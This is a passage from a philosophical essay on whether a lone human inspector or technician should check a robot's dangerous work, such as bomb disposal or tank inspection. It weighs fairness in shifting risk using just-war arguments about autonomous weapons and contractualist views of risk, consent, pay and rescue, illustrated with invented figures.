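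Strawser himself did not think the principle required autonomous weapons. He believed that moral objections outweighed it, according to Erich Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). One objection was that machines lack the judgement to decide whom to kill. That objection has little force against a robot that cuts a wire or measures rust.

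### Objections from the ethics of war

Some replies to Strawser concern only combat. The law professor Paul Kahn argues that soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because they threaten each other, a justification that a drone operator far from the battlefield lacks. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, answers that this reasoning would also forbid foreign troops to stop a genocide of defenceless people, since nobody was threatening the troops. Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, argues that when one side is far better protected than the other, it may lose its justification for going to war at all. These arguments don't apply to bomb disposal or tank inspection, where there is no opponent to treat unfairly.

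Another objection is that drones make attacks more frequent because the attacker risks less. In civilian work, a shipowner might similarly keep a corroded ship in service longer once no surveyor had to enter its tanks. But cheaper and safer inspections could also be more frequent, which would benefit the crew.

The most applicable objection comes from Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must try to avoid killing civilians even at some risk to themselves. Olsthoorn gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo War, in which about 500 civilians died but NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook commented that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where they would have been in greater danger. A hospital that moves its technician behind a wall likewise protects the technician but leaves patients somewhat less safe.

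Olsthoorn replies that drones may remove this conflict. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures, so it may be safer for both the crew and the civilians. Insisting on a pilot would then endanger both groups just to prove the pilot's courage. The same would be true of sending an inspector into a tank that a camera could examine equally well.

Riesen would extend Strawser's principle to psychological harm and guilt. He argues that guilt, like pain, does more harm when concentrated, and that one person in agony is worse than a hundred people in slight pain. Autonomous weapons would spread the blame for mistakes among designers, companies and regulators. This is a reason not to leave a lone overseer responsible for a machine. But Elish's cases suggest that the public tends to blame the nearest operator, so blame may not spread much while there is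 still an operator.

### What counts as a fair redistribution of risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some autonomous weapons on different grounds. An army that sends robots instead of soldiers removes the danger to its soldiers but exposes the other side's civilians to the robots' errors. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether this redistribution of risk is fair, and they set two conditions. The civilians must be less likely to be wrongly killed than in a war fought by human soldiers, and their risk must be as low as technology allows.

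They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new danger, because the dam could burst, but they are better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

Simpson and Müller do not require everyone to benefit equally. They compare several policies, some taken from the philosopher James Lenman, for 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Without any policy, 40 people would be expected to die.

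| Policy | Resulting risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise some people's risk to lower everyone else's | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the rest | 11 |
| Protect half the people completely and halve the risk to the others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to a quarter | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

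They reject the second policy, although it causes fewer deaths than the first, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. Protecting half the people completely is acceptable if the equal version is impossible, since it makes no one worse off. Autonomous weapons that met their conditions would also make no one worse off, because soldiers would be fully protected and civilians would be somewhat safer.

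The same reasoning applies to the invented nuclear job. Much like the rejected policy, giving the last step to one worker reduced the collective dose but raised that worker's dose sixfold. When all ten workers shared the step, each received a smaller dose than before the robot arrived, although the collective dose was higher than with one worker.

The one-person rule in bomb disposal can be fair by this standard if the unit shares out the jobs, even though a lone technician faces more danger on a job than each member of a pair would. Suppose the chance of death is 1.5 in 1,000 for a technician working alone and 1 in 1,000 for each member of a pair. If two technicians take turns, each faces an average of 0.75 in 1,000 per job, which is less than if they always went together.

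Civilian work differs from war in ways that mostly strengthen the worker's claim. A soldier can be punished for refusing an order, but a civilian can usually resign, so a civilian employer has less authority to demand a dangerous act. The employer's reason for demanding it, such as profit, is often weaker too. A human check also shifts danger from outsiders to the worker, the reverse of Simpson and Müller's robots, which protect soldiers and endanger outsiders. A fair employer would have to consider whether the worker, as well as the public, is in more danger than before the machine arrived. That comparison is impossible for a new job, such as retrieving melted fuel at Fukushima, which nobody did before there were machines for it.

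### One inspector and a whole town

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a serious harm to one. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts, perhaps jokingly, that most people would agree.

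Scanlon's contractualism holds that we must be able to justify an action to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. Adding up the viewers' disappointment would be a mistake, because nobody experiences the total.

A human check usually prevents deaths rather than disappointment, and it exposes the worker to a risk of harm rather than certain pain. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Some judge it before anyone knows who will be hurt, and give less weight to a person's objection the less likely that person is to suffer. Others give full weight to the objection of whoever will turn out to be hurt, if somebody is almost certain to suffer.

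Suppose a robot inspects the water tanks of a town of 50,000 people, and one inspector then climbs in to check its findings (all figures invented). The check reduces each resident's yearly chance of dying from contaminated water from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. The inspector has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being killed while checking.

| View | What it compares | Supports the check? |
|---|---|---|
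| Add up expected deaths | 0.1 residents saved and 0.001 inspectors killed per year | Yes |
| Judge before anyone knows who will be hurt | A benefit of 1 in 500,000 to each resident and a risk of 1 in 1,000 to the inspector | No |
| Judge from the viewpoint of whoever is hurt | About a 1 in 10 chance that some resident dies for lack of the check, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the inspector dies | Yes |

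Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends judging risks before their outcomes are known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates Frick's view with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg in each child. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick favours the second because it is in every child's interest beforehand, even though about 1,000 will die. But if a vaccine were certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors could already name, he would prefer the one that paralyses a leg.

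Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who will either kill one hostage or mildly but permanently disfigure 25 others. On Frick's view, we should save the one hostage if we know who it is. If we don't know, we should let the villain kill, because that gives every hostage better prospects.

The town would have a similar problem if it chose its inspector by lot. Before the draw, each resident would have only a 1 in 50 million chance of being chosen and killed, and the check would lower their risk by 1 in 500,000, so Frick's view would permit it. Once the town had drawn a name, the same view would seem to forbid sending that person. An employer could exploit this by assigning dangerous shifts at the last minute.

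Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that judging risks from the viewpoint of whoever is hurt would forbid air travel, because falling aircraft parts will eventually injure someone on the ground who never flies. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which judging risks by their outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging them beforehand may turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

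A rare disaster creates another difficulty. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) sets out a version of the outcome-based view that gives less weight to a victim's objection if there may be no victim. Suppose the contamination would kill 1,000 residents at once, but only once in 10,000 years. The check would still save 0.1 residents a year on average, but the chance that any resident dies without it in a given year would now be 1 in 10,000, lower than the inspector's risk. Unless we add up the residents' objections, this version would rule out the check, which seems wrong when the town would lose as many people on average.

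Steuwer proposes a third approach, which depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. If a leak had already begun and was certain to kill one resident with an undiagnosed allergy, that person could object to certain death, even though nobody knew who they were. If chance had yet to determine the victim, each resident could object only to a tiny risk. On this approach, the inspector should go in if the leak has already begun, but perhaps not if it is only a future possibility. The answer then doesn't depend on what people happen to know, but an employer could rarely tell whether the victim's fate was already settled.

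Frick accepts that the number of lives saved can matter if it is large enough. In one case, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or use the money to cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. He would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If it covered 1,000 other miners, it would be expected to save 20, and he thinks the company should choose the safety work at some number like that. The tank check saves 100 residents for each inspector it kills, so he might accept it too.

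Rüger objects that this brings in utilitarian reasoning whenever contractualism gives an unwelcome answer. John (2014) also concludes, in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, that judging risks beforehand may not be enough for a complete ethics of risk. Tolerability limits are a practical compromise, because they cap the danger to any one person and let planners add up lives below the cap. The dispute also matters less as the inspector's job becomes safer. If remote cameras reduced the inspector's risk to 1 in a million, all three views in the table would support the check.

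### Consent, pay, training, duty and rescue

An inspector who freely accepts the danger has much less reason to complain about it, so consent could justify the tank check even on Frick's view. This justification is convincing if, for example, a ship surveyor knows the yearly risk, could move to a desk job at similar pay and may refuse to enter a particular tank. It is much weaker if the surveyor lives in a remote port with only one employer. It fails if the employer hides the risk by reporting the hours the drone has saved without mentioning that most of the danger was in the hour that remains.

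Agreeing to a job's risks does not mean agreeing to greater ones when the job changes. When the company in the earlier example bought a drone and kept only one of its four ship surveyors, that surveyor's yearly risk more than tripled. Consent also does not excuse a wasteful order. The Kaiten pilots were volunteers, but their commanders still had a duty not to sacrifice them for a minimal gain in accuracy.

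Extra pay can be a fair exchange for a small, well-understood risk, as when a bridge inspector with other job offers chooses to work beside traffic for a higher wage. It is a poor justification when an employer pays a $2,000 danger bonus every year rather than buy a $500 camera that would remove the danger.

The timing of the payment also matters. Endörfer discusses a farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. He argues that the farmer deserves compensation for the arm, not just a small sum for having been at risk, and that judging risks beforehand cannot explain why. The point seems to apply to workers too, although they receive wages. Suppose a bereaved family should receive $2 million. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death is then worth $2,000 a year, but if the worker died in the first year, a yearly bonus would leave the family at most $2,000.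 Insurance that paid them the full $2 million would cost the employer about the same on average.

Training justifies sending one person instead of another if it makes the job safer. A bomb technician who can recognise a second device is less likely than a patrol officer to step on it. But training does not make anyone more resistant to radiation, and it can be out of date by the time someone needs it. It can also become a reason to send the same expert every time, until that expert's yearly risk is far higher than anyone else's.

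A professional's duty to face danger is strongest when they knowingly chose a dangerous role and others depend on them. A doctor who chose to work with infectious diseases should not abandon a patient for being infectious, provided the hospital supplies protective equipment. The duty is much weaker for a technician hired to repair equipment and later told to stand beside the X-ray beam and load a robot. Olsthoorn argues that even in the armed forces, restraint in using violence defines the profession more than willingness to take risks does. If so, a duty to face danger depends on what facing it achieves for others, and the duty ends when a machine can achieve the same thing.

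Rescue can justify risks that would be unacceptable in routine work. If someone is trapped beside a bomb and the robot cannot reach them, a technician may reasonably accept danger that no employer could impose to protect property. But a worker who rushes into an airless tank without breathing equipment will probably become a second casualty. An employer who could have foreseen the emergency should have arranged a safer rescue rather than relying on a colleague's bravery.

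### People who never agreed to the machine's errors

If workers may refuse dangers they did not accept, so may people outside the job whom a faulty machine could kill. Their claim is in some ways stronger. The residents who drink the town's water did not choose the robot, are not paid for the danger and have no training to help them notice its mistakes. Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car, never agreed to take part in the test.

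Simpson and Müller consider an argument that compares civilians at risk from autonomous weapons to pedestrians in an imaginary world where only one group owns cars. The pedestrians face a new danger, have not consented to it and gain nothing from it, so someone is to blame whenever a car runs one of them over. Simpson and Müller reject the comparison for weapons that leave civilians safer than human soldiers would, because those civilians gain something. But the civilians still have not consented to the risk of malfunctions, so Simpson and Müller think governments must decide how reliable autonomous weapons have to be, test them thoroughly and license them before use. They borrow the idea of a required level of reliability from civil engineering, where officials set standards for bridges, so it applies easily to inspection robots and self-driving cars.

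Their first condition also limits how far an employer may protect a worker at the public's expense. Suppose that before the town bought its robot, human inspectors alone kept each resident's yearly risk at 2 in a million, and that the robot without a check would raise it to 3 in a million. Withdrawing the inspector would leave the residents worse off than before the robot, which Simpson and Müller would consider unfair. They explicitly reject the idea that soldiers may reduce their own risk by increasing the risk to the other side's civilians.

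The residents' claim has limits. McMahan suggests that people being rescued by foreign soldiers may have to share some of the soldiers' risk. If the robot also made the town's water cheaper or more reliable, its residents might similarly have to accept slightly more risk than the most dangerous possible inspection would pose to them. A passer-by whom a delivery robot might hit gets no such benefit and has more reason to object.

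The residents are also entitled only to protection, not to have a person inside the tank provide it. If a camera and an engineer in an office kept their risk at 1 in a million, the residents would have no reason to complain that the inspector had stayed outside.
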